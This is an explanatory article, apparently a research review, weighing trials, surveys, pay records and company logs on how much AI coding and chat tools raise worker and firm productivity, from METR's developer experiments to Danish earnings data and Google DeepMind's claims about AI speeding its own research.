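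If a colleague for whom AI halves the time on each of ten similar jobs refuses to join the trial for that reason, the true saving for the two developers together is 36.5%, but the trial's estimate is still 5%. Recruiting more people like the first developer would only narrow the confidence interval around 5%, without correcting the error.

Even after jobs entered the trial, some developers were less likely to finish those randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished jobs were the longest, the trial underestimates the average time without AI and therefore the time AI saves. Agents also make working time hard to measure. If a developer gives an agent a job, spends 40 minutes on something else and then takes ten minutes to check the result, it isn't obvious whether the job took ten minutes or 50.

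METR (2026) concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound. That depends on developers knowing which jobs AI helps with most, and there is reason to doubt this because developers in the early-2025 trial were wrong about whether AI helped at all. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the follow-up data and estimates a speedup of 6% across all jobs, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster, though the highest of 57 results is probably partly luck. The difference between the 6% and 12% estimates suggests that developers can predict to some extent which jobs suit AI, even if they predict the size of the gain poorly, but nobody can check this directly for the jobs they withheld from the experiment.

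Each remedy has drawbacks. METR could randomise developers instead of jobs, so that each person works either always or never with AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular jobs, but enthusiasts would be even less willing to join, and the results would be less precise because developers differ so much. It could also set everyone the same exercise, as Peng and colleagues did, but this would lose the realism that made METR's first trial valuable. More people might follow the rules in short, well-paid experiments. But trials get more expensive as developers become less willing to work without AI, which is why METR (2026) has also tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of agents at work.

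### Unfamiliar code and what programmers learn

If AI slowed METR's developers partly because they knew their code well, it should help programmers who are new to a tool. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Both did the work at Anthropic or through its fellowship programme. Participants had 35 minutes for two short exercises, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

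The group with AI was not significantly faster (p = 0.391, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time). Four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second exercise, while everyone with AI finished, so the time limit probably hides part of the benefit. On the quiz, the AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17% (p = 0.010). The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had run into more errors during the exercises and had to fix them alone.

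In a pilot with 20 people, the group with AI was clearly faster, but recordings showed that those without it were getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. When Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, the AI group was no longer significantly faster. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that a measured speedup depends heavily on how much other help the control group gets.

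Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The four who gave the whole task to the AI were the fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The four who repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix errors did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. These groups are very small, and because people chose their own approach, stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

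Agents appear to help people produce code but leave them understanding it less well. For *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and the other half used a chatbot that supplied only general snippets of five lines or less. The agent group was faster and met more of the requirements, and its novices did as well as its experts, but its members did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then extended their game with help from only the chatbot. The agent group did little better than the others on this task, despite starting with a better program. Because both groups had some AI help, the trial does not estimate the gain over working without it.

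Code written with AI may be no harder for other people to work with. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers with AI assistants finished a task in unfamiliar technology with a median time 30.7% shorter than those without. Other developers then extended the programs without using AI or knowing whether it had helped to write them. The researchers found no significant difference in how efficiently they extended programs written with and without AI. Together with the students' results, this suggests that skipping the learning mainly hurts the programmer who does it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether that programmer later loses more time than AI saves at the start.

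### Newer tools and newer trials

The slowdown measured in early 2025 does not describe current tools, because the trial used models that are now several generations old in a setting that was unusually hard for them. The ten developers who returned for the follow-up did better with the tools of late 2025, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. People's refusal to work without AI, even for pay, also suggests a greater speedup, though they may just find the work more pleasant with it. The early-2025 trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

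The size of the current gain is much less certain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, he calculates that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output at the company. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption would overstate the gain if agents write longer code for the same purpose.

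Trials published in the second half of 2026 don't settle the question. *Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which developers built two screens of an app from detailed designs. AI cut the average time by 47% to 69%, depending on the technology, and in the best case from almost nine hours to under three. The task was well specified, so the result is more comparable to that of Peng and colleagues than to METR's.

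Studies are also hard to compare because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 indicators of productivity and related outcomes in the literature on AI coding assistants, while a single study typically uses five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one simple answer for all circumstances. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, reports that most controlled experiments have found that developers work faster with AI, while a few found no significant difference or found that developers spent a lot of time checking the AI's output.

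The largest recent trial tested a coding agent on people who write code as part of another job. Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, starting in March 2026, and surveyed them and a control group for six months (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). Those with access started 14% more research projects that used data than the control group, but did not submit or post more papers.

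The 14% is the effect of being offered the agent, which changed behaviour only modestly. 42% of those with access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Anthropic recruited only researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, so the trial leaves out enthusiasts, as METR's follow-up largely did for a different reason. Researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more than those who had not, though a selection effect could explain that.

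Six months is a short time to take a study from an idea to a finished paper, so the extra projects may still turn into papers. They may also be delayed by work that the agent does not speed up, such as thinking through the argument or answering critics. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find a similar delay in software companies, where agents raise coding productivity but the code then waits longer for colleagues to review it.

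## What workers and executives report

Surveys cost far less than trials and can reach jobs that no trial has covered. However, to report how much time AI saved them, people have to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. Developers in METR's early 2025 study estimated this so badly that they mistook a slowdown for a speedup. Some surveys suggest that AI has doubled the value of people's work, and others that it has changed almost nothing. A good part of the difference comes from who replies and what exactly the question asks.

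### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. They had 12 years of programming experience on average, and half regularly used Claude Code.

METR found these people through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part, though staff and their contacts were much more likely to. About 70% of participants received money, $200 on average. People who finish a long questionnaire about AI may well have thought about it more than their colleagues, or hold unusual views on it, so their answers can't be generalized to all technical workers.

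The survey had one question about speed, on how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable":

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
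- What fraction of the value of your work would you have delivered without AI?

Someone whose work is worth twice as much with AI should answer two months to the first question, about two copies to the second and one half to the third. The median answers implied that AI made work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR had expected the first and third questions to give matching results, but they didn't. Wording alone can therefore change the typical implied gain from 40% to 100%.

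The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast, cutting the time for a task by two-thirds. METR asked one of the value questions for several dates. The median answer was a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and an expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR points out that 1.3 times is roughly what the developers in its early-2025 trial believed at the time, which is not very reassuring.

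### Why speed exceeds value

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. AI does nothing for most of her work, but it lets her build a website for her data in four hours, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. She spends the other 36 hours as usual. Doing everything she did that week without AI would have taken 156 hours, so she can truthfully say that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. (METR uses almost the same numbers to illustrate the problem.)

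Without AI, though, she would never have spent three weeks on a website. She would have spent the four hours on her ordinary work. If the website is worth as much to her project as six hours of that work, her 40-hour week was worth 42 ordinary hours, a value gain of 5%.

Her choices also limit how large the gain in value can be. The website must be worth at least four hours of ordinary work to her, because she chose it over four more hours of that work, but less than 120, because she would not have built it by hand. If she judges such things well, AI multiplied the value of her week by between 1 and 3.9. The speed figure is the top of that range.

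Many people now use AI for quick tasks of this kind that were not worth doing before. These tasks account for much of the time people say AI has saved them, so their totals overstate the benefit. Comparing times can also understate it. If AI lets the researcher carry out an important analysis that she could not have done at all, the comparison will miss most of the benefit.

METR expected a larger gap between speed and value than it found. One possible reason is that people find value hard to judge and think about speed instead, which METR suspects is common in surveys of this kind. If so, even the value figures are probably too high.

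### Reasons to doubt the answers

METR checked for contradictions, such as a respondent reporting a large gain on one question and a loss on another. It removed ten of the original 359 respondents for a pattern of such problems. Only about a third of respondents had no anomalies, but most of the anomalies were minor, and most of the main results do not depend on how strictly METR excluded respondents.

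METR's own employees reported smaller value gains than any other group. They know about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the usual tendency to overestimate gains. METR weakly favours this explanation, but the employees may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. Two others described feats that METR doubts current agents can manage. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspects the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

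The median respondent also said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That seems to fit with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence. It did not know people's salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from employer and location. Some respondents offered more than their entire estimated salary. An employee is also the wrong person to ask, because most of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer. METR suggests that a future survey should ask employers instead, and should really take away some people's access for a month, which would give respondents a reason to answer carefully. (Experiments that measure what AI is worth to consumers have used real payments for the same reason.)

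### Estimates from transcripts

Transcripts of work with coding agents avoid some of these problems because they record what a person asked for and what the agent did. A researcher at METR collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026. The AI model GPT-5 read shortened versions and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The researcher measured the time staff actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed something to the agent.

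The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time with it, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became.

One reason is that the model's estimates are rough and probably too high. METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were longer. When several staff members estimated their own savings on particular days, their figures were all lower than the model's.

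The transcripts also contain only the work that people chose to give to an agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours at four times the usual speed and then spends four hours in meetings. That day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the gain for the whole day is 2.5 times. Even this assumes that all the extra coding was worth doing. If the researcher had only needed to do coding that would take four hours without AI, AI would shorten an eight-hour day to five hours, and the gain would be 1.6 times.

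Some of the extra work was optional. One staff member looked back at eight completed pieces of work and judged that three and a half of them would not have been done without AI. Those three and a half made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Running several at once may be a real improvement that trials don't measure when developers must do one task after another. But people who run several agents also need more tasks to give them, and the extra tasks may matter less.

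### Hours saved across the US workforce

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64, weighted to represent the whole population. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* presents the results. In August 2026, 40.5% of employed people used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for work. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using it, and it saved them 2.1% of all working hours.

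The figures for May were slightly higher. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which Bick and his co-authors wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put use at work at 45%. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that generative AI assisted 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2% in the second quarter. Growth may have paused over the summer, though one survey round can easily dip by chance. Savings have clearly risen since late 2024, when they were 1.4% of hours, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

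The estimate of time saved comes from a single question. People who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week said how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. The answers ranged from less than one hour to more than four, so nobody could report that AI had slowed them down, as it did METR's developers, and someone who had saved 20 hours could only choose "more than four". Everyone who had not used AI counts as having saved no time.

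The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that in November 2024, users estimated that AI saved them 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers was much lower because most had not used AI that week.

The latest figures also imply that AI cuts the time tasks take by about 28%. Out of every 100 hours of work, people spend 5.3 using AI and save 2.1, so the same tasks would have taken 7.4 hours without it. That saving is similar to those in trials of office work, and much less than the two-thirds that METR's respondents reported.

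Part of the difference is due to who took part in the surveys. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Use ranges from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers, and METR surveyed people near the top of that range.

Occupation can't explain all of the difference, though. In November 2024, Americans in computing and mathematical jobs estimated that AI saved them 2.5% of their working time. METR's respondents put their value gain for March 2025, four months later, at 30%, equivalent to 12 extra hours of work in a 40-hour week. METR's sample probably included more enthusiasts, and the national survey would have recorded 12 hours as "more than four". METR's respondents were also recalling a period a year earlier.

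Bick and his co-authors estimated the productivity gain from hours saved by combining the survey answers with data on hours and wages in a standard model of national output. Savings of 1.4% of hours implied that productivity was 1.1% higher than it would have been without generative AI. A later update put savings at 1.6% and the productivity gain at up to 1.3%, according to Quality Digest. If the ratio still holds, the latest savings of 2.1% imply a gain of about 1.7%.

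These are estimates of what the saved time could produce, so they are too high if workers spend some of it resting. But the survey misses any task that a company has automated completely, because no worker is left to report the hours saved.

### The executive survey

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing business surveys, three of them run by central banks. The organisers of the American and British surveys recruit executives by phone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. Paid online surveys of executives, by contrast, can attract a great many impostors.

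In all, 69% of the firms used AI. Over the previous three years, 89% had seen no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, and more than 90% had seen none on employment.

These are shares of all firms, including the 31% that did not use AI. Even if every firm in the 11% that reported an effect on productivity used AI, about 84% of AI users reported none. The survey also defined AI broadly, to include robots, autonomous vehicles and older kinds of machine learning. Only 41% of firms used large language models to generate text.

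Press reports have made the result sound more dramatic than it is. The headline *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) suggests that the respondents were chief executives, but in the British survey 64% were finance directors and only 14% were chief executives.

Executives reported an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years and practically no change in employment. Yotzov and colleagues calculated these averages from five answer choices, counting a small effect (up to 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

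The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, cut employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8%. The Americans expected the largest productivity gain, 2.3%, followed by the British at 1.9%, while the Germans and Australians expected 0.9%. Even so, 60% of all firms expected no effect on productivity.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that these forecasts deserve some trust because executives are good at predicting their own firms' sales and employment. One set of their data gives this some support. Firms that had expected their sales to grow ten percentage points faster than other firms' later saw them grow about five points faster on average. But executives get much less practice at judging AI's effect, because they find out every year whether their sales forecasts were right but never see what their sales would have been without AI.

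*Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis of about 490,000 earnings calls held by American companies. Roughly 95% of the remarks linking AI to productivity were about future gains, a share that has changed little since 2023. Executives have a reason to sound hopeful in front of investors, but the companies that speak well of AI have also raised their investment and research spending, so they seem to believe what they say.

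### Why workers and executives disagree

In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American employees, using the same questions that executives had answered. The table compares the employees' average answers with those of American executives.

| Effect of AI at the respondent's own firm | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee, past three years | +0.24% | +0.49% |
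| Number of employees, past three years | −0.09% | +0.33% |
| Sales per employee, next three years | +2.25% | +0.92% |
| Number of employees, next three years | −1.19% | +0.45% |

Employees and executives both thought that AI had raised productivity by less than half a percent or so, and employees expected smaller gains over the next three years than executives did. Yet in the survey by Bick and his co-authors, at about the same time, American workers reported saving 2% of all working hours. The two surveys had different samples, but the contrast suggests that the answers depend more on the question than on the respondent's position. Workers notice time saved on their own tasks but don't necessarily think their employer sells more as a result.

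They may be right. In the Copilot trial, workers spent over an hour less on email each week but did not finish more documents. Other steps can also hold up the work. Lichtenberg points out that two people still have to find a time to meet, however fast AI has made their research.

Executives could also overlook a real gain. Sales per employee varies for many reasons, and few finance directors could pick out a 1% improvement due to AI. If every firm that reported no effect had gained 1%, the true average would be about 1.2% instead of 0.29%. That is close to the 1.3% that Bick and his co-authors derived from workers' answers, so the two kinds of survey conflict less than they first appear to.

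Competition can also keep gains in output from raising revenue. Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed, one of the economists who analysed the investor calls, argues that what AI makes more abundant will probably become less valuable. An agency whose staff write twice as many advertisements may earn no more if its rivals have done the same and prices have halved. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about sales volume, which should exclude price changes, but the executives may well have been thinking of revenue.

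Executives may not know how much AI their staff use. Executives themselves use it for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, and the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* cites a news report that nearly half of American employees use AI tools their employer has banned. Estimates of how many firms have adopted AI vary widely. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that about 18% of firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. The American part of the executive survey put adoption at 78% of firms, but that survey gives more weight to larger firms, which are more likely to use AI, and it asked about a long list of technologies.

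Executives can probably judge AI's effect on employment better than workers can, since they decide how many people to hire. British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Existing employees might hardly notice that, because nobody they know would lose a job. But such plans are uncertain, and not all employers share them. Most firms in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, a survey of businesses in and around Arkansas and Missouri, expected little or no change in staffing from AI over the next year and said it was helping their existing staff produce more.

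## Company records and pay data

Pay records and software logs do not depend on anyone's opinion of how much AI helped, though they seldom show what caused a change.

### Danish pay records

The most detailed study of pay is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, in which Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly help, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 25,000 replied each time. The pay records run to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

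Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had no encouragement and did not use them. People who used them on their own initiative earned about 4% more. These gaps existed before ChatGPT, so they are not evidence that using AI raises pay. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's earnings had changed since November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. If users' pay rises from $5,450 to $5,750 a month while non-users' pay rises from $5,000 to $5,275, both groups have gained 5.5%, and none of the gap between them counts as an effect of AI.

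On this measure, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages. The confidence intervals rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects above 1%. Many accounts still quote that figure, but the newer result is slightly less precise.

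The 2% limit also depends on subtracting a trend from before chatbots arrived, when users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than other people's. This can also remove part of an effect that builds up slowly, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge in their results on job changes. Their month-by-month estimates, which leave the trend in, rule out effects above 3%.

The earlier version reported an average time saving of 3%. Workers therefore probably did not receive the whole saving as higher pay, but they could have received half of it without the study detecting the increase. For the claims adjuster who earns $40 an hour and works 160 hours a month, a 2% rise would be worth $128 a month, more than six times the price of her subscription. A pay effect too small for this study to detect could therefore still exceed the subscription price.

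Workers who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day, or over 12% of an eight-hour day, had seen their earnings grow no faster than those of non-users. The same was true of people who used chatbots daily, and of those whose employers provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training. Consistent with the pay records, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

AI may still have raised output. The Danish data on companies' finances stopped in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard could measure what workers earned but not what they produced. Employers may have kept any gain or passed it on to customers. Workers may also have overestimated the gain, as METR's developers did.

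A comparison of users with non-users also misses any effect that is the same for both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects must have been small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in the Danish economy held steady at 20%.

### Job changes and young workers

Chatbot users changed occupations more often than non-users. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This doesn't mean that chatbots raised their pay by that much, because people often change jobs to earn more. The job change may also have led to the chatbot use, if people new to a job find chatbots especially useful.

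Employers' records, like workers' pay, showed no clear effect from chatbots. Total hours changed about as much at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at others, and the data rule out a difference of more than 2%. This bears on a widely discussed fall in jobs for young people. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found this fall in records from the payroll company ADP. In mid-2025, the occupations most exposed to AI employed about 6% fewer Americans aged 22 to 25 than they had in late 2022, but more older people.

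Denmark had a similar decline in several of its exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it did not happen at the firms that had adopted chatbots. Young workers' share of employment fell by 0.6 percentage points, and the largest effect their data allow would explain about 0.14 points of that. Firms might still have hired less because they expected AI to do the work later, which a comparison based on actual adoption would miss.

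*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* reports rising earnings in the more exposed American occupations and little effect on unemployment. This conflicts less with the Danish result than it seems to, because comparing whole occupations is less precise. Demand for accountants, for example, can rise for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The Danish study avoids this problem by comparing accountants with other accountants.

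### Firms that adopt AI

Output per worker is closer to what most people mean by productivity, and some researchers have data on it for firms. These data are hard to interpret because better firms tend to adopt new technology earlier. In Denmark, a firm that was twice as productive as another before chatbots became available was 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage their use.

The simplest approach is to compare firms without adjusting for why some adopted more AI than others. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) examines revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that it was not consistently higher at firms that had adopted AI more deeply. The gains may not have arrived yet. Outside the technology sector, it may also be that firms with less productive staff were keener to adopt AI, which would hide a real benefit. Revenue per employee is a rough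 measure too, since it rises when a company raises its prices.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) compares firms by their exposure to generative AI instead of by whether they adopted it. It measures exposure as the share of a firm's payroll that, before November 2022, went to occupations whose work generative AI can perform. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so adopting it cannot have affected that share. The study then tests whether productivity changed more at the more exposed firms within each industry.

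The study estimates the effect of using AI by sorting firms into fifths by exposure and comparing neighbouring groups. Suppose productivity rose by 1% in one fifth and 1.5% in the next, and that 20% of firms in the first and 30% in the second use AI. If exposure matters only through AI use, the extra 0.5 percentage points come from the extra 10% of firms using AI, which must have gained 5% on average (0.5 divided by 0.10). Ni and colleagues used the same kind of division for Alibaba's agents.

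The result becomes unreliable when neighbouring groups have similar adoption rates, because a small error in a small denominator changes the result a lot. The method also fails if exposed firms were already improving faster, or if something else affected them at the same time. For example, swings in demand for online services after the pandemic may have affected firms with many programmers and marketers unusually strongly.

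Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used another method, with data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They matched each European firm with American firms of similar size in the same sector, with similar investment, innovation, financing and management, according to their column quoted in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. They then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict adoption by the European firm. For example, an unusually energetic director may lead a Portuguese manufacturer to adopt AI, but does not influence adoption by American firms.

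By this method, adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, with no loss of jobs. The estimate could still be wrong if something affected firms on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, if demand for a certain kind of product surged everywhere, firms making it might have become more productive and bought more AI in both places, without one causing the other.

The 4% is for AI in general, not only assistants, and medium and large firms received most of the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute it to capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment and software. They cite the fact that employment did not fall, but that alone does not rule out a gain in efficiency. If they are right, labour productivity rose without a matching rise in total factor productivity, and part of the 4% has to pay for the extra equipment. They also report that workers at firms with AI earn more, but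 the Danish records show that such a gap can predate the technology.

A 4% gain among adopters is far above the 0.29% that executives reported across all firms, but still small compared with the gains in most trials. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds this contrast between experiments and official records more widely, and suggests that firms need time to reorganise work and make other investments before they get the full benefit.

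### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority created a natural experiment by forcing OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for several weeks. Italian programmers lost access whether or not they tended to adopt new tools early, while programmers elsewhere in Europe kept it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Experienced Italian users became less productive at routine tasks, as one would expect if ChatGPT had been helping them. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code after the ban.

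This reverses the usual finding that beginners gain most. Beginners may have been spending time on wrong answers that experienced programmers could spot and discard, though the change in output does not show this directly. The American customer-support agents also had an assistant tailored to their job, whereas ChatGPT in early 2023 was a general tool with no access to a programmer's project.

The ban was also an imperfect experiment, because Italians could get round it with software that disguises a user's location, and could still use other coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. People who suddenly lose a tool also have to relearn old habits, so the short-term loss from a ban need not equal the long-term gain from the tool. The result is a reason not to assume that everyone benefits, but it is about a model that programmers have long since replaced.

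### From writing code to delivering it

Software companies keep detailed logs of what happens to code after someone writes it. Programmers usually work on a change in a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and later merge it into the main branch, the shared version from which the company releases its product. CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code when it changes. Each run is called a workflow, and throughput is the number of workflows in a given period.

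CircleCI's data on 28 million workflows show average throughput 59% higher than a year earlier, according to Thoughtworks' *The delivery gap is the strategy gap*. But CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that the median team's throughput rose only 15% on feature branches and fell 7% on the main branch. Even among the top tenth of teams, feature-branch activity grew by almost 50% while main-branch activity hardly changed.

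The 59% is an average, which a few teams can raise substantially. If 20 teams each run 100 workflows a day, and one of them increases to 1,280 while the rest stay the same, the average rises by 59% but the median doesn't change. The actual rise seems to have been similarly uneven, as daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* reports that it was heavily concentrated in the top 5% of teams.

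Even that group's results may not mean much. In *More code, less delivery*, a blog post about the report, Bowley points out that the average run of automatic checks in the report's data lasts six seconds, hardly long enough to test anything properly. One team apparently runs 130,000 workflows a day. Bowley still finds it credible that teams have trouble merging their extra code.

CircleCI sells tools for testing and delivery, so its conclusion that these now hold companies back suits its business. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, has been telling its clients the same thing. The figures compare one year with the next, without a comparison group of teams that didn't use AI. They also count workflows, which don't reliably track how much software a team releases. An agent that tests the same change five times adds five workflows, while a team that merges its changes in larger batches may run fewer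 on the main branch and release just as much.

CircleCI reports that 70.8% of main-branch workflows now succeed, which it describes as the lowest rate in more than five years and blames on code written by AI. If CircleCI is right about the cause, some of the time saved in writing code is spent fixing it. A later check of more than 20 million workflows from March 2026 found that the gap between the leading teams and the others was widening (Schmitt, 2026, *5 takeaways from the State of Software Delivery Q2 Pulse report*).

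### The arithmetic of speeding up one stage

Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours of work, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent planning, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, those 30 hours become 15 and the total falls to 85, a saving of only 15%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would still take 70 hours.

According to Amdahl's law in computer science, if a stage takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the new total is [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*] times the old one.

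| Speed of writing code | Total time if writing was 30 of 100 hours | Total time if writing was 60 of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 85 hours | 70 hours |
| Five times as fast | 76 hours | 52 hours |
| Instant | 70 hours | 40 hours |

The totals in the first column improve little after the early gains. Going from twice as fast to five times as fast saves nine hours, and going from five times as fast to instant saves only six more.

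These totals assume that people can move freely between stages, so that a programmer who finishes early helps with reviewing. If they can't, the gain may be zero. For example, a team might write 10 changes a week and have reviewers who can check 10. If AI raises the writing to 15 a week, the reviewers still approve only 10. After four weeks, 20 changes are waiting, which is two weeks of reviewing, and the company has released nothing extra.

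The team's output can also fall. If AI-written changes take 8% longer to check, the reviewers get through about 9.3 a week, 7% fewer than before. CircleCI's median team had a drop of the same size, though slower reviewing may not have been the cause. The team could still get at least part of the gain from AI by moving programmers into reviewing or automating some of the checks.

### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

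AI companies are a good place to look for large gains because they have the newest models and many staff who know how to use them. Google says AI now writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review the code. Google also says that agents and developers together completed one complicated code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year before.

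Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, although AI has automated some parts of the research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), published by Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

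A month later, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a quite different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, not a machine that redesigns itself unaided.

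Both accounts could be true. If each advance in AI is harder than the last, progress would have slowed without AI's help, so a steady trend would be partly due to AI. Nobody can observe how the laboratory would have done without AI.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Google sells AI, so its executives benefit from saying that it works very well. The October finding is part of an assessment of the risk that AI research could escape human control, where a large acceleration would be unwelcome news. Still, that finding refers to a measured trend, and it fits the arithmetic, because faster coding helps little if people still have to steer most changes and wait for experiments to run.

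### Where the saved time goes

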